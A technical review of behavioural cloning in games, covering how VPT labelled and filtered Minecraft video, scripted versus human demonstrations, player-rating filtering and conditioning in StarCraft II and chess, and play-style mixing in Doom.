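All three programs almost always made a wooden pickaxe once they had a crafting table, while Kanervisto's clone did so in only half of such games in the first round of the competition and a fifth in the second. The three programs had therefore largely solved the problem of early crafting actions. The higher scores of the two ForgER versions don't show how much phasing out the human data helped, because the 2019 winner also phased it out.

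## Minecraft at scale: cleaned video, narrower fine-tuning sets and scripted players

The MineRL collection holds a little over 500 hours of play, far less than the Minecraft video available online. Those videos show what the player saw but not which keys the player pressed, so a clone cannot learn from them directly. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used a second network to guess the missing key presses, then trained a clone on about 70,000 hours of video. They knew almost nothing about the players' skill or intentions.

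### Guessing actions from video

OpenAI first paid people to play Minecraft while a recorder saved the screen, key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. Applicants needed no experience of the game, and the early instructions were to play as usual.

The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out which action a player took at each frame of a video. It uses the frames after the action as well as those before it. If the view rises and falls over the next few frames, for example, the player probably jumped. The clone's task is harder because it must predict the action before the effect is visible. On recordings kept out of training, the inverse dynamics model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

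This network then labelled the online videos with predicted actions, and the researchers used ordinary behavioural cloning to train a model with half a billion parameters on the labelled videos.

Wrong guesses are a recording fault that affects every player in the videos. To measure their effect, Baker and colleagues trained several labelling networks on different amounts of play by paid players, had each network label the same videos, and trained a separate clone on each set of labels. The clones crafted nothing unless the labelling network had learned from at least 10 hours of play, and made no crafting tables below 50 hours. There was little or no further gain beyond 100 hours. The remaining label errors are therefore unlikely to have held the main clone back, though they may be more frequent for players whose style or mouse settings differ from those of the paid players.

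Some players display their controller in a corner of their videos. *NitroGen* describes a network that finds the controller in the picture and reads the joystick positions and buttons from it. This can capture button presses that have no visible effect in the game. The method only works for players who choose to show their controller, and they may not play like everyone else.

### What the video filters removed

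OpenAI searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained words such as "multiplayer" or "playstation". This left about 270,000 hours of video. Paid workers then sorted 8,800 frames into clean and unclean. Clean frames came from survival mode, where players must gather their own materials, and had no added logos or webcam pictures. A classifier trained on these frames cut the collection to about 70,000 hours.

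The two filters mainly removed recording faults and differences in purpose. A player in creative mode, for instance, has unlimited blocks, so a clone that copied this player would start building without gathering wood. Neither filter measured how well anyone played, and the search terms may even have favoured skilled players, since a guide for beginners usually comes from someone who knows the game.

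The researchers tested the classifier on videos of the early game. They trained one small clone on 14,785 hours of uncleaned video and another on 2,094 hours of cleaned video, using the same amount of computing for each. The clone trained on cleaned video made about ten times as many crafting tables as the other. It also made some wooden tools, while the other made none. Because the computing was equal, the clones were trained on 20 passes through the cleaned data but only 2.8 through the uncleaned data. The extra passes probably don't explain the gain, since new data is usually more useful than repeated data.

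### Idle frames and faults in the published recordings

OpenAI's players pressed nothing and left the mouse still in 35% of frames. They were waiting for something in the game, pausing between actions or taking a break. Early clones often idled in over 95% of frames. A clone that copies the previous action could idle this much, because one idle frame usually follows another, but OpenAI did not test this explanation.

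The researchers compared clones trained on all frames with clones trained on data from which they had removed every idle frame, only runs of at least 3 idle frames (0.15 seconds), or only runs of at least 21 (about a second). Filtering generally raised crafting rates, and the three-frame rule worked slightly better than the other two filters. With one training run for each, the small differences between filters could be luck. The three-frame rule could plausibly be better, though, because it preserves double clicks in the inventory. A double click consists of a press, a frame without a press and another press, and removing every idle frame can turn it into one long press. The researchers had already trained their largest clones on data with no idle frames when they discovered this.

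Like the ten-headed MineRL clone, a clone with a separate output for each key can idle even if its training data contains no idle frames. Baker and colleagues found that such a clone idled often. They replaced the separate outputs with a single choice among 8,641 combinations, plus another output for the mouse movement. The new clone idled far less, but its crafting rates were about the same, so the extra idling does not seem to have hurt the old clone much.

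Idle frames remain a problem in newer collections. According to the description of the *NitroGen Dataset*, anyone who wants to reproduce the original results has to filter these frames out.

Some recording faults depended on the player's computer. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the public page for the project's code and recordings, lists a fix in version 6.10 of the recorder for the scaling of mouse movements on Macs while a menu was open. In earlier recordings, the same mouse movement in a menu could therefore produce different data on a Mac than on a Windows computer.

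The published code for reading the recordings introduced another fault. *VPT actions data loading bug*, a post by a developer of a program that simulates multiplayer Minecraft, explains that the code drops the fractional part of every camera movement. A turn of 5.625 degrees becomes 5 degrees, and one of 0.9 degrees becomes zero. Most camera movements in the dataset are under 3 degrees, so the relative errors are often large. If the player pressed no keys during a 0.9-degree turn, the frame looks idle, and a filter for idle frames would discard it. Players who aim with many small movements would lose more of their data than players who make larger ones.

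The code's maintainers confirmed the bug but left it in place. It is unclear whether the bug affected the original clone, because OpenAI describes its published training code as a rough demonstration and not an exact copy of the code the researchers used.

### Fine-tuning on narrower sets

Baker and colleagues tested the general clone in 2,500 games of 60 minutes each. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per game, compared with 5.44 in an hour for the paid players, and never progressed to wooden tools.

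The researchers then fine-tuned the general clone by training it further on smaller, chosen datasets. One contained about 3,000 hours of online video with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". The other contained about 420 hours of paid players building a simple house from scratch in a new world. The table shows how many times more items the fine-tuned clones collected or crafted than the general clone.

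| | Early-game videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks | 6.1 | 59 |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafting | 5.5 | 59 |
| New kinds of item | none | wooden and stone tools |

The early-game result is good evidence that mixing players with different purposes hurt the general clone's performance. The early-game videos were already in its training data, so fine-tuning added no new recordings. It gave more weight to players who, like the clone, were starting a new world. Those players supplied only about 4% of the hours in the general data.

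The house-building recordings differed from the online videos in other ways too. Their action labels were correct because the recorder had saved the real key presses. The players all had the same task, and many spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and stone tools. The picture came from the same version of the game as the tests. After a few steps of fine-tuning on house-building, clones also became better at predicting the paid players' other recordings, so part of the gain probably came from adapting to the picture. Fine-tuning on 420 hours of the same players' ordinary play would show how much of the gain came from the shared task.

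The factor of 213 also overstates the clone's improvement, because a player rarely needs more than a few tables. If the starting rate was again 0.19 tables per game, the fine-tuned clone made about 40 an hour, seven times as many as the paid players. It may have kept repeating the opening minutes of a house-building session, since the recordings were much shorter than the 60-minute tests.

A clone trained only on the narrow house-building recordings did far worse than one that had first learned from the online videos, and clones made stone tools only after training on the full 70,000 hours. Training on many players' videos therefore helped the clone learn general skills, even though it played poorly before fine-tuning.

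The house-building set produced the better clone, but the early-game set was better preparation for later training. Both fine-tuned clones were trained further with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The house-building clone improved faster at first, but the early-game clone overtook it after 800,000 games. In the main run, the early-game clone obtained a diamond in almost 20% of games, compared with 15% for people given the same goal. The wider range of play in the early-game videos may have given that clone more skills to build on.

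Baker and colleagues also tried to separate players' purposes without discarding any videos. Some players say what they are about to do, so the researchers gave a clone captions of the players' speech as an extra input. In preliminary tests, the captions steered the clone's behaviour only weakly.

### Tasks without a score

Quality filtering needs some measure of success. In the diamond competition, entrants could use the reward, and a forum discussion titled *Dataset manipulations* confirmed that they could drop recordings that never reached a diamond. The BASALT competition, also in Minecraft, had no programmed reward to filter by.

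Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, set four tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score automatically:

- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build an animal pen in a village and put a pair of animals in it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything

People judged the programs by watching two videos of the same task and choosing the better one. A rating system similar to the one used in chess turned these choices into scores. The organisers supplied human demonstrations of every task, but entrants did not have to use them.

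The instructions for the 2022 demonstrations, which OpenAI published, asked players to quit the game when they had finished. Players had up to three minutes for the cave and five for the waterfall and the pen, so quitting early indicates that the player considered the task done. It is little evidence of quality, because one player might pour a bucket of water off the nearest ledge and quit while another looks for a good view.

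Filtering by speed could make the data worse. The instructions forbade players from digging down from the surface to reach a cave, and digging may well be quicker than searching. If a few players broke this rule, a filter that kept the fastest recordings would tend to keep theirs.

Entrants were allowed to collect other kinds of human feedback, so they could have asked people to compare the demonstrations the way the judges compared programs. This would take far more time than sorting recordings by score. The results would also depend on the taste of the people comparing, who may disagree about which waterfall is more beautiful. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues) later turned the demonstrations and judging data into a standard benchmark. It treated completed demonstrations as successful, without grading how good each was.

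Filtering demonstrations for quality would not remove differences in strategy, such as whether a player builds the walls or the floor of a house first, because excellent demonstrations can use either order.

### Human clips against scripted play

Programs can also replace the human players. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, trained clones on scripted play and tested whether they performed better than clones trained on the same amount of human play. Each script reads the exact positions of objects from the game's internal data, plans its actions and carries them out through ordinary keyboard and mouse commands. An automatic check discards every failed attempt.

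The human data came from OpenAI's paid players. It consisted of 96-frame clips, each 4.8 seconds long and labelled with an event it contained, such as breaking a certain block. Both clones received the current frame, but no earlier ones, and written instructions for the task.

The tasks came from OpenHA, a Minecraft benchmark with three groups: mining and using objects, working in menus, and combat. Liu and colleagues used 429 tasks for training and held out 136 others. For each training task, they took nearly equal amounts of play from both sources, totalling 8.7 hours per source. Both clones started from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter network that handles text and images, and made five passes through their data. A third clone made three passes through all 40.4 hours of human clips available for the training tasks. The tests used game worlds that appeared in neither source.

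The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the three groups. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Passes | Scripted, training tasks | Human, training tasks | Scripted, held-out tasks | Human, held-out tasks | Scripted lead, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 21.1 | 39.7 | 21.7 | 18.0 (11.6 to 24.0) |
| 2 | 57.1 | 40.1 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 12.3 (4.7 to 19.9) |
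| 3 | 61.8 | 45.5 | 50.1 | 40.4 | 9.7 (2.1 to 17.9) |
| 4 | 67.1 | 39.0 | 52.6 | 37.0 | 15.6 (6.0 to 25.3) |
| 5 | 63.8 | 45.6 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 18.3 (11.1 to 25.5) |
| 3, with 40.4 hours of human play | | 52.7 | | 40.6 | |

The scripted clone led by 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points on the held-out tasks. From the second pass on, it also beat the clone trained on 40.4 hours of human play on both training and held-out tasks. With smaller datasets, from about half an hour to 4.4 hours per source, the scripted clones led by 10.5 to 27.5 points on training tasks.

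The intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for chance variation in training, and the researchers trained only one clone on each 8.7-hour set. That variation may matter, because the human clone's score on training tasks fell by 6.5 points between the third and fourth passes and then recovered. Still, a lead at every pass and every dataset size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the lead depends partly on how the score is averaged. Each group counts for a third of the score, but the held-out set has 13 combat tasks and 74 menu tasks, so one combat task counts nearly six times as much as one menu task. If all 136 tasks counted equally, the lead would be between about 3 and 14 points.

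The results also differ between groups. The next table shows success on the held-out tasks after three passes.

| Training data | Mining and objects | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, 8.7 hours | 64.8% | 31.8% | 53.8% |
| Human, 8.7 hours | 52.6% | 37.8% | 30.8% |
| Human, 40.4 hours | 49.0% | 45.9% | 26.9% |

More human play improved the menu results but did not help with mining or combat. On the menu tasks seen in training, the larger human set also scored higher than scripted play, at 51.5% against at most 44.5%. A shortage of human clips therefore seems to explain the weak menu results better than it explains the weak combat results.

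### Why the scripts did better

The clone trained on scripted play may have done better because a script always acts the same way in the same situation, while the human clips mix the habits of several players. But the two sources also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

The human clips match their instructions less closely than the scripted ones, because a script works on the instructed task from the first frame to the last. If a human player breaks some leaves while walking towards a village, the clip gets a label for breaking leaves, although much of it shows the player walking past trees. A clone trained on this clip learns to respond to "break leaves" by walking.

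The scripts also played expertly, and the check removed their failures. The human clips contain the required event, but a player may have missed several times before succeeding. A script also has no reaction time, so its actions match the current frame, whereas human actions lag behind it. This delay might be one reason the gap was so large in combat, where targets move.

The scripted set may also contain more separate examples. Liu and colleagues collected 31,494 scripted Minecraft episodes totalling 26.9 hours, or about 3 seconds each. At that average length, 8.7 hours would contain roughly 10,000 attempts, compared with about 6,500 human clips.

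The scripts had access to the positions of objects that the clone could not see, so a script might turn towards a target that was still out of view. This should have made the scripts harder to copy, but the clone trained on them still did better.

The comparison therefore shows that clean, expert and well-labelled demonstrations are better than short clips from ordinary play, but not how much of the benefit comes from removing differences between players. A more direct test would compare clips from one person with the same number of clips from many people, matched for tasks and success. OpenAI's recordings should make this possible, because each file name includes a pseudonym for the player.

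Three of the paper's five authors work at Roblox, which runs a platform for user-made games. The paper promotes a way to generate training data from automatically built games, many of them on Roblox, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that scripted play can replace human recordings. However, the matched comparison used only Minecraft data, and the paper includes the menu results that favour human play.

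Their broader comparisons are less reliable. The full version of their clone, trained on 150.3 hours of scripted play, succeeded in 69.6% of OpenHA attempts, while OpenAI's clone, trained on 70,000 hours of human video, succeeded in 3.5%. But OpenAI's clone cannot take instructions, so it attempted the tasks without being told what they were.

### Conflicting habits without human players

Liu and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of pooling. They trained clones on three kinds of scripted Roblox play: combat, dodging, and traversal (running and jumping through obstacle courses). They then tested the clones in Last Stand, a dodging game not in the training data. Random play scores about 0.09.

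| Training data | Score in Last Stand |
|---|---|
| Dodging | 0.744 |
| Dodging and combat | 0.812 |
| Dodging and traversal | 0.427 |
| All three | 0.428 |

Adding traversal to the training data cut the score by more than 40%. The clones had picked up a habit of moving forward, which is useful on an obstacle course but made them fall sooner in Last Stand. Adding combat also halved the share of dodging in the training data, but the score did not drop, so the smaller share cannot explain the drop caused by traversal.

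All the demonstrations were successful and came with instructions, so neither a quality filter nor better labels would have removed the conflict. Each score comes from only ten games, but the 95% intervals for the two mixed pairs do not overlap (0.354 to 0.499 with traversal and 0.663 to 0.961 with combat).

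## StarCraft II: using player ratings to filter, fine-tune and condition

Researchers working with the Atari and Minecraft recordings have to estimate a player's skill from a final score, a completion time or whether the player finished the task. StarCraft II replays include better information, with a match-making rating for every player and a winner for nearly every match, so researchers can filter by skill and by result separately. They can also keep all the games and give the rating to the clone as an input.

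### From all ranked games to the top 22%

The 800,000 games in Vinyals and colleagues' 2017 collection came from players across the whole ladder. Fewer than 1% are at the level of Master, the second-highest of seven leagues, so a clone that treats every recorded action alike learns almost entirely from players below that level. The first clones predicted the player's next command correctly about 38% of the time, and the correct command was among their five most likely choices about 87% of the time. The researchers measured how well a clone played by counting the army units it built, which increased during training.

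Mathieu and colleagues started from about 20 million public games. They kept only games from a few versions of StarCraft II, which left nearly 5 million, and then required a player rating above 3500, which left 1.4 million. These games contain more than 30 years of play by players rated from 3500 to nearly 7000. Players rated above 6000 supply only about 2% of the episodes.

Mathieu and colleagues measured how often each clone beat the strongest built-in opponent that gets no unfair advantages, such as extra resources. Other researchers seem to call this opponent Elite. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (Opanowicz, 2021) mentions players' estimates that Elite plays at the level of the Silver or Gold league, two of the lower leagues. A person in the top 22% would presumably beat Elite almost every time, so a clone that wins 84% of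 its games against it is probably much weaker than the people it learned from.

### Stricter filters made the clone worse

If better players make better examples, a clone trained only on the best players should do well. Mathieu and colleagues tested this with the four settings below. The last column converts each win rate $p$ into an Elo lead over the built-in opponent, $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a gain of a few percentage points reflects a larger difference in playing strength at 90% than at 50%.

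| Main training | Episodes | Fine-tuning | Episodes | Games won | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | none | | 84% | 288 |
| Above 6000, wins and losses | 64,894 | none | | 65% | 108 |
| Above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | none | | 51% | 7 |
| Above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | Above 6200, wins only | 21,836 | 89% | 363 |

Raising the rating limit from 3500 to 6000 lowered the clone's performance by 19 percentage points, and removing the losing players' data lowered it by another 14. Fine-tuning the broadly trained clone on experts' games gave the best result.

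The researchers trained only one network per row because of the cost. They argue that their results are unlikely to be due to chance because their conclusions are consistent. The drops of 19 and 14 points are too large to dismiss, but the 5-point gain from fine-tuning is less certain on this evidence.

The most likely cause of the drops is a shortage of data. StarCraft has three playable races, each with different units and buildings, and the games took place on ten maps, which gives 90 combinations of player's race, opponent's race and map. On average, each combination has about 31,000 episodes in the broad dataset, 721 in the expert dataset and 361 in the expert wins. A clone trained only on the expert wins therefore has few examples of any particular match-up to learn from, however good the players were.

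A clone trained on a small dataset also goes through each recording more often. If the researchers used their standard budget of 10 billion observations for both clones, the broad clone went through its data about three times and the clone trained on expert wins about 240 times, assuming that the expert episodes are of average length. That much repetition makes a network more likely to memorise particular games instead of learning what they have in common.

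A separate test that varied the number of episodes supports this explanation. With 10% of the dataset, or about 278,000 episodes, the clone won nearly as often as with all of it. It did considerably worse with smaller datasets. The two expert sets contain 2.3% and 1.2% of the episodes, well below the size at which performance began to drop.

This test cannot show whether expert episodes are better than the same small number of ordinary ones. Mathieu and colleagues trained its clones with smaller updates and a higher learning rate than their standard clone, and used each clone's best win rate during training instead of its final one. A direct comparison would train a clone on 64,894 episodes drawn at random from the broad set and keep everything else in the filtering test the same. If that clone won fewer than 65% of its games, the experts' play helped, but not enough to make up for having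 less data.

In Q\*bert, by contrast, keeping only the top 5% of episodes produced a much better clone. An Atari player chooses among 18 joystick actions in a game that always starts the same way, so a few dozen episodes can cover the opening. The Q\*bert volunteers also included complete beginners, whereas everyone in the StarCraft set was in the top 22%. Filtering the StarCraft set therefore removed less bad play and sacrificed more variety.

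### Why keeping only wins can hurt

The wins-only set has exactly half as many episodes as the set with both wins and losses. Much of the 14-point drop may come from having fewer episodes, since even the larger set had too few. Removing the losing sides also does little to raise the standard of play, because matchmaking pairs players of similar rating.

The losing side's recordings may even be especially useful to a clone, because they show how strong players defend with fewer units or less income than their opponent. Winners are sometimes behind too, but less often and usually by less. A clone makes more mistakes than an expert, so it will often fall behind and need examples of what an expert would do in that position. Mathieu and colleagues did not test this, and a fair test would compare equal numbers of winning and losing episodes.

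### Training on everyone, then on experts

The best of the four clones learned from both datasets in turn. It first learned to mine, build and move an army from the 2.8 million episodes in the broad dataset. Fine-tuning on the 21,836 expert wins then used much smaller adjustments, so that the clone changed its choices without losing those general skills.

Fine-tuning added another billion observations, making the clone's training 10% longer. The extra training alone is unlikely to explain the fine-tuned clone's higher win rate, because the researchers found that a clone without memory stopped improving after 10 billion observations.

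How a network is fine-tuned can also matter, even if the data is no better. Opanowicz trained a small clone on about 18,000 games, then fine-tuned it with larger updates, without switching to stronger players. He also saved several versions and kept the one that did best in short test matches. Its win rate against an easy built-in opponent rose from about 25% to 63%. The 25% figure comes from a version saved after three days of training, so some of the gain is due to longer training.

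This is less of a concern for Mathieu and colleagues' result, because they used updates of the same size in both stages and had already reduced the adjustments almost to zero by the end of the first. The expert games are therefore the most plausible reason for the gain. Fine-tuning on 21,836 randomly chosen episodes would test this.

The fine-tuned clone also did better than the broad clone in a tournament among trained programs, with a rating of 1485 compared with 1380. That 105-point gap corresponds to the fine-tuned clone winning about 65% of games between the two.

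The fine-tuning set differs from the broad set in both player rating and game result, so it is unclear which part of the expert filter helped. Mathieu and colleagues did not publish a version that included experts' losses. Leaving out losses may do less harm once the clone has learned the basics from broad data than it did in the filtering test.

### The same recipe in other clones

AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's 2019 program that reached the top league, also began as a clone of human players before reinforcement learning improved it. Mathieu and colleagues tested its clones with and without fine-tuning. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller program trained in the same way, which plays only as the Zerg race against other Zerg. The table shows how often the clones beat the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat.

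| Clone | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues | 21,836 winning episodes above 6200 | 84% | 89% |
| AlphaStar, one network per race | top-level games | 82% | 94% |
| TStarBot-X | 1,500 replays with a player above 6200 | 85% | 90% |

Fine-tuning raised the win rate in all three cases. AlphaStar gained the most, equivalent to 265 rating points in the same tournament, compared with 105 for the newer clone. The cause of this difference is unclear because the two programs differ in many details, including an input that describes a player's strategy.

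The TStarBot-X result is weaker evidence than it appears. Han and colleagues tested clones in sets of 100 games. If the 85% and 90% come from such sets, the 5-point difference could easily be due to luck in the test games.

In the same project, Han and colleagues got a larger gain by reweighting actions before fine-tuning. They reduced the weight of waiting and of a common all-purpose command, and increased the weight of rare commands by up to ten times. This raised the win rate from 68% to 85%, even though they didn't select better players. In Minecraft, giving rare actions more weight did not help. StarCraft may differ because it has many rare commands, such as the one for each kind of building, and a player needs a good number of them in every game.

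Fine-tuning on experts' games did not make the clones play like experts. Han and colleagues report that their fine-tuned clone sometimes lost to players in the Platinum league, two leagues below Master. They attribute this to the small network and the narrow range of games. Compounding error probably contributes too, because after one poor decision a clone may soon face a situation that never arose in the recorded games of players rated above 6200.

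In games without a public rating, researchers have to find the experts themselves. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent to play the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive by cloning 95 hours of play from public servers, then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of expert clips. Like the broad StarCraft set, the public-server data covers many situations and players of mixed skill. The final agent matched the game's medium-difficulty built-in opponents, but that result alone does not show how much the expert clips contributed. Pearce and Zhu also describe the public recordings as noisy, so the expert clips may have helped because they were recorded more accurately as well as because they showed better play.

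### Giving the clone a rating

Skill conditioning separates strong and weak players without discarding either. During training, the clone receives the observation $s$ and the rating $m$ of the player who made the recording, and it predicts that player's action. With enough data, it learns the probabilities

$$p(a \mid s, m) = \sum_i w_i(s, m)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

This is the mixture formula from the rock example, except that the weight $w_i(s, m)$ is player $i$'s share of the frames that players with rating $m$ recorded in that situation. The clone therefore mixes only players of the same rating.

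When the clone plays, there is no human player to supply a rating, so Mathieu and colleagues set the rating to the highest value.

In the rock example, setting the rating input to the strong players' level would reduce the weak players' weight to zero and raise the clone's success rate over ten steps from 6.1% to the strong players' 81.7%. The weak players' recordings would still help the network learn to recognise rocks and paths.

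This is harder with real data because few players are near the top of the scale, so the network has to learn what the highest setting means mostly from how play changes between ratings of 3500 and 6000. This works well if the trend continues, but top players may do some things that no trend among weaker players would predict.

A high rating given as input may also conflict with the game state. After a bad mistake, the clone may be in a position that only low-rated players reach. The rating input is still high, but no recording pairs that position with a high rating, so the prediction depends on how the network generalises.

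Matchmaking mostly pairs highly rated players with each other, so conditioning a clone on a high rating also implies a strong opponent. The clone might then defend against attacks that a weak built-in opponent would never make.

Conditioning on a rating does not separate equally skilled players who follow different plans. A clone conditioned on a rating of 6500 can still mix one expert's early attacks with another's patient build-up. Mathieu and colleagues describe their clone as a smoothed version of all the policies in the data, even though it takes a rating as input.

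How much the rating input helps in StarCraft is unknown. Mathieu and colleagues' paper, including its appendix, does not compare a clone that receives the rating to one that doesn't, or the same clone at different rating settings. Testing one clone at different settings would need no further training. If it won as often when set to 3500 as when set to 6500, the network must have ignored the rating. Opanowicz also gave his clone the player's rating, rounded into bands of 1,000 points, but did not report its effect.

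The filtering table gives some indirect evidence about conditioning, because every clone in it had the rating input. The clone that won 84% was trained on all the data and set to the highest rating, yet fine-tuning on expert games still added 5 points. Conditioning had therefore not captured everything that could be learned from the expert games. The expert-only clones could gain little from the input, since the players in their data all had similar ratings.

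### Why a win tells the clone less than a rating

Return-conditioned cloning works in the same way but uses the result of the game as the input. During training, the input is whether the player went on to win. In play, the researchers set it to "win" and hope that the clone acts as winners do. Mathieu and colleagues found that this made no difference to performance, and the clone seemed to ignore the input.

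Bayes' rule shows why this can happen:

$$p(a \mid s, \text{win}) = p(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{win} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{win} \mid s)}$$

Suppose that players attack in 20% of the recordings of some situation, and that attacking raises their chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Then 20.8% of the eventual winners attacked, compared with 19.2% of the losers. Knowing the result hardly changes the prediction and lowers the average loss by about 0.0002, so training does little to make the network use it.

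A rating can be far more informative. Suppose instead that half the recordings come from strong players, who attack 35% of the time, and half from weaker players, who attack 5% of the time. The overall share is again 20%, but knowing the rating lowers the loss by about 0.08, nearly 400 times as much as before. These numbers are invented, but in StarCraft rating is strongly linked to at least one behaviour, speed. Better players act faster, and the clone has to predict the delay before each action, so the rating should help with almost every prediction.

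Much of a game's result also depends on things other than the current action, including later decisions and the opponent's play. Vinyals and colleagues trained networks to predict the winner from one moment of a game. The networks were no better than chance during the first two minutes and were right 65% of the time after 15 minutes.

Mathieu and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. One is that opponents add uncertainty. A risky attack may win because the opponent happened to be looking elsewhere, and the label then marks the attack as part of winning play.

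Their other reason is that the method cannot join the good parts of different games. One player may open well and lose through a late blunder, while another opens badly and recovers to win. The ideal clone would copy the first player's opening and the second player's ending, but a single label for each whole game marks the good opening as losing play and the bad one as winning play.

Wins and losses are also not comparable across skill levels, because the loser of a professional match would easily beat the winner of a match between beginners. A rating avoids this problem because it summarises many games against different opponents. However, it cannot show which of a player's games went badly, so an expert's careless game counts as much as their best one.

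Mathieu and colleagues also used the game results to train networks that estimate the chance of winning from each position. Three programs that used these estimates to favour actions leading to better positions achieved tournament ratings between 1548 and 1578, above the fine-tuned clone's 1485. These programs go beyond behavioural cloning, but their ratings show that the results contain useful information that the return-conditioned clone did not use.

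### Whether a chess clone plays at the chosen level

Chess provides better evidence on skill conditioning because researchers have compared clones' moves and strength with those of players at many ratings. The original Maia clones used a separate network for each 100-point rating band instead of taking the rating as an input. Such narrow filtering was possible because each band had 12 million games, compared with 64,894 episodes for the StarCraft experts.

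Maia-2 takes the player's rating as an input and clearly uses it, since its predictions for weak and stronger players differ in every position that Jiao and colleagues collected.

A recent program takes the rating as part of a written instruction. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, connected a language model to a chess engine and rewarded it for matching the moves of players at different ratings. It matched 53% of human moves on the test set from the Maia research and 49% on games by grandmasters, games with little time left and games between unequal players. In one position with a threatened checkmate, the network's attention was concentrated on the mating pattern when the instruction set the rating at 2000, but spread over the pieces when it set the rating at 1100.

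The researchers also asked 12 players rated 1700 or higher to judge whether their opponent was human. The players correctly identified the program in 39% of trials. The researchers attribute its human-like play to the engine's internal information and state that the program was not trained on human moves. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that it was rewarded for matching human moves, so the study is better evidence that rating-based imitation works than that it arises without human examples.

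However, a clone can match many of a player's moves without playing at the player's strength. A clone that matches 53% of the moves could lose its queen on one of the other 47%, or play all of them better than the player would. Its strength also depends on how it chooses moves. Always choosing the most likely move made the Maia clones play above the level of their training games.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested playing strength directly with Allie, a chess clone that also takes a rating as input. Allie played online against people rated from 1000 to 2600, and its strength differed from theirs by only 49 points on average. It did this by searching ahead through possible moves, for longer in positions where people would think longer. The version without search was substantially further from its opponents' level, so the rating input alone was not enough to match their strength.

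## StarCraft, Doom and Counter-Strike: keeping different play styles apart

A rating does not show which plan or style a player follows, and some ways of playing are easier for a clone to copy than others.

### Equal scores, unequal clones

In Kanervisto and colleagues' health-gathering test in Doom, all three human players had perfect scores, but their clones averaged between 4 and 11 points. Filtering by score would therefore have kept everyone's games. Each average comes from about 1,800 test games spread over three training runs, so luck in the test games cannot explain the gap.

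The researchers believe the players' habits explain the result, but it is unclear which habits might have mattered. Some players may have turned towards a medical kit only when it was on the screen, which gives the clone a visible reason to turn, while others turned early from memory. Or a player who sometimes bumped into walls may have given the clone examples of how to get away from them.

Players of different skill can also get the same score. The game stops after one minute, so a player who barely survived scores the same as one who was never in danger.

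A clone trained on pooled data from all three players scored slightly below the best single-player clone. But in the Deathmatch scenario, where the player fights a room full of enemies, the pooled clone beat all three single-player clones. Kanervisto and colleagues attribute this to the wider variety of enemies, weapons and items in Deathmatch, which makes more data useful. Each player recorded about 15 minutes of Deathmatch, compared with about 20 minutes of health gathering.

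In both scenarios the pooled clone had three times as much data as each single-player clone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing players. In health gathering, the additional data seems to have made up for most of the harm from mixing. Measuring that harm would have required training the pooled clone on only a third of each player's games.

### A cautious player and an aggressive one

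In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2024) also compared clones trained on one player with clones trained on several, using Doom II matches between people. They recorded ten players in 41 matches and had enough data to study six of the players. Maps of the players' movements showed clear differences in style. Some ran straight for the centre of the arena, where most of the fighting happened, while others stayed near the edge.

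The researchers trained a separate clone on each of the three players who won most often, and a pooled clone on all three. The clones then fought the game's built-in opponents. The table shows averages per match.

| Player | Style | Player's kills | Player's deaths | Clone's kills | Clone's deaths | Clone's damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointlessSolitaire | Aggressive | 20.1 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 1,294 |
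| NebulousFellow | Balanced | 15.8 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 1,200 |
| LeanCeiling | Cautious | 15.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1,134 |
| All three pooled | | | | 11.0 | 11.2 | 1,462 |

Clones trained on a single player kept some of that player's style. The cautious player's clone, like the player, spent less time in the centre and died least often. The players' numbers are not directly comparable with the clones', because the players fought other people. A low death count alone is also weak evidence of caution. A clone of the three weakest players died only 8.7 times because it often got stuck in the corridors, away from the fighting.

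The clone trained on the players' pooled data fought better than any clone trained on a single player, but it died as often as the aggressive player's clone, so the cautious style had largely disappeared. A developer who wants a cautious opponent would have to use the weaker clone trained only on the cautious player.

The pooled clone also had about 20% more kills and damage than a clone trained on all the players. The all-player clone therefore had roughly 9 kills, about the same as the two better single-player clones. Adding the weaker players' recordings seems to have cancelled the benefit of more data. These averages come from only eight games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

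### Choosing a point on a map of strategies

Strategy conditioning is meant to combine the advantages of pooled and separate clones. It works like skill conditioning, but the clone receives a description of the player's strategy instead of a rating.

*Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* (Justesen, González Duque and colleagues, 2019) tested a StarCraft II clone that decided only what to build or research next. A simple scripted program handled everything else, including the fighting. The data came from 7,777 Terran-versus-Zerg matches, seen from the Terran side.

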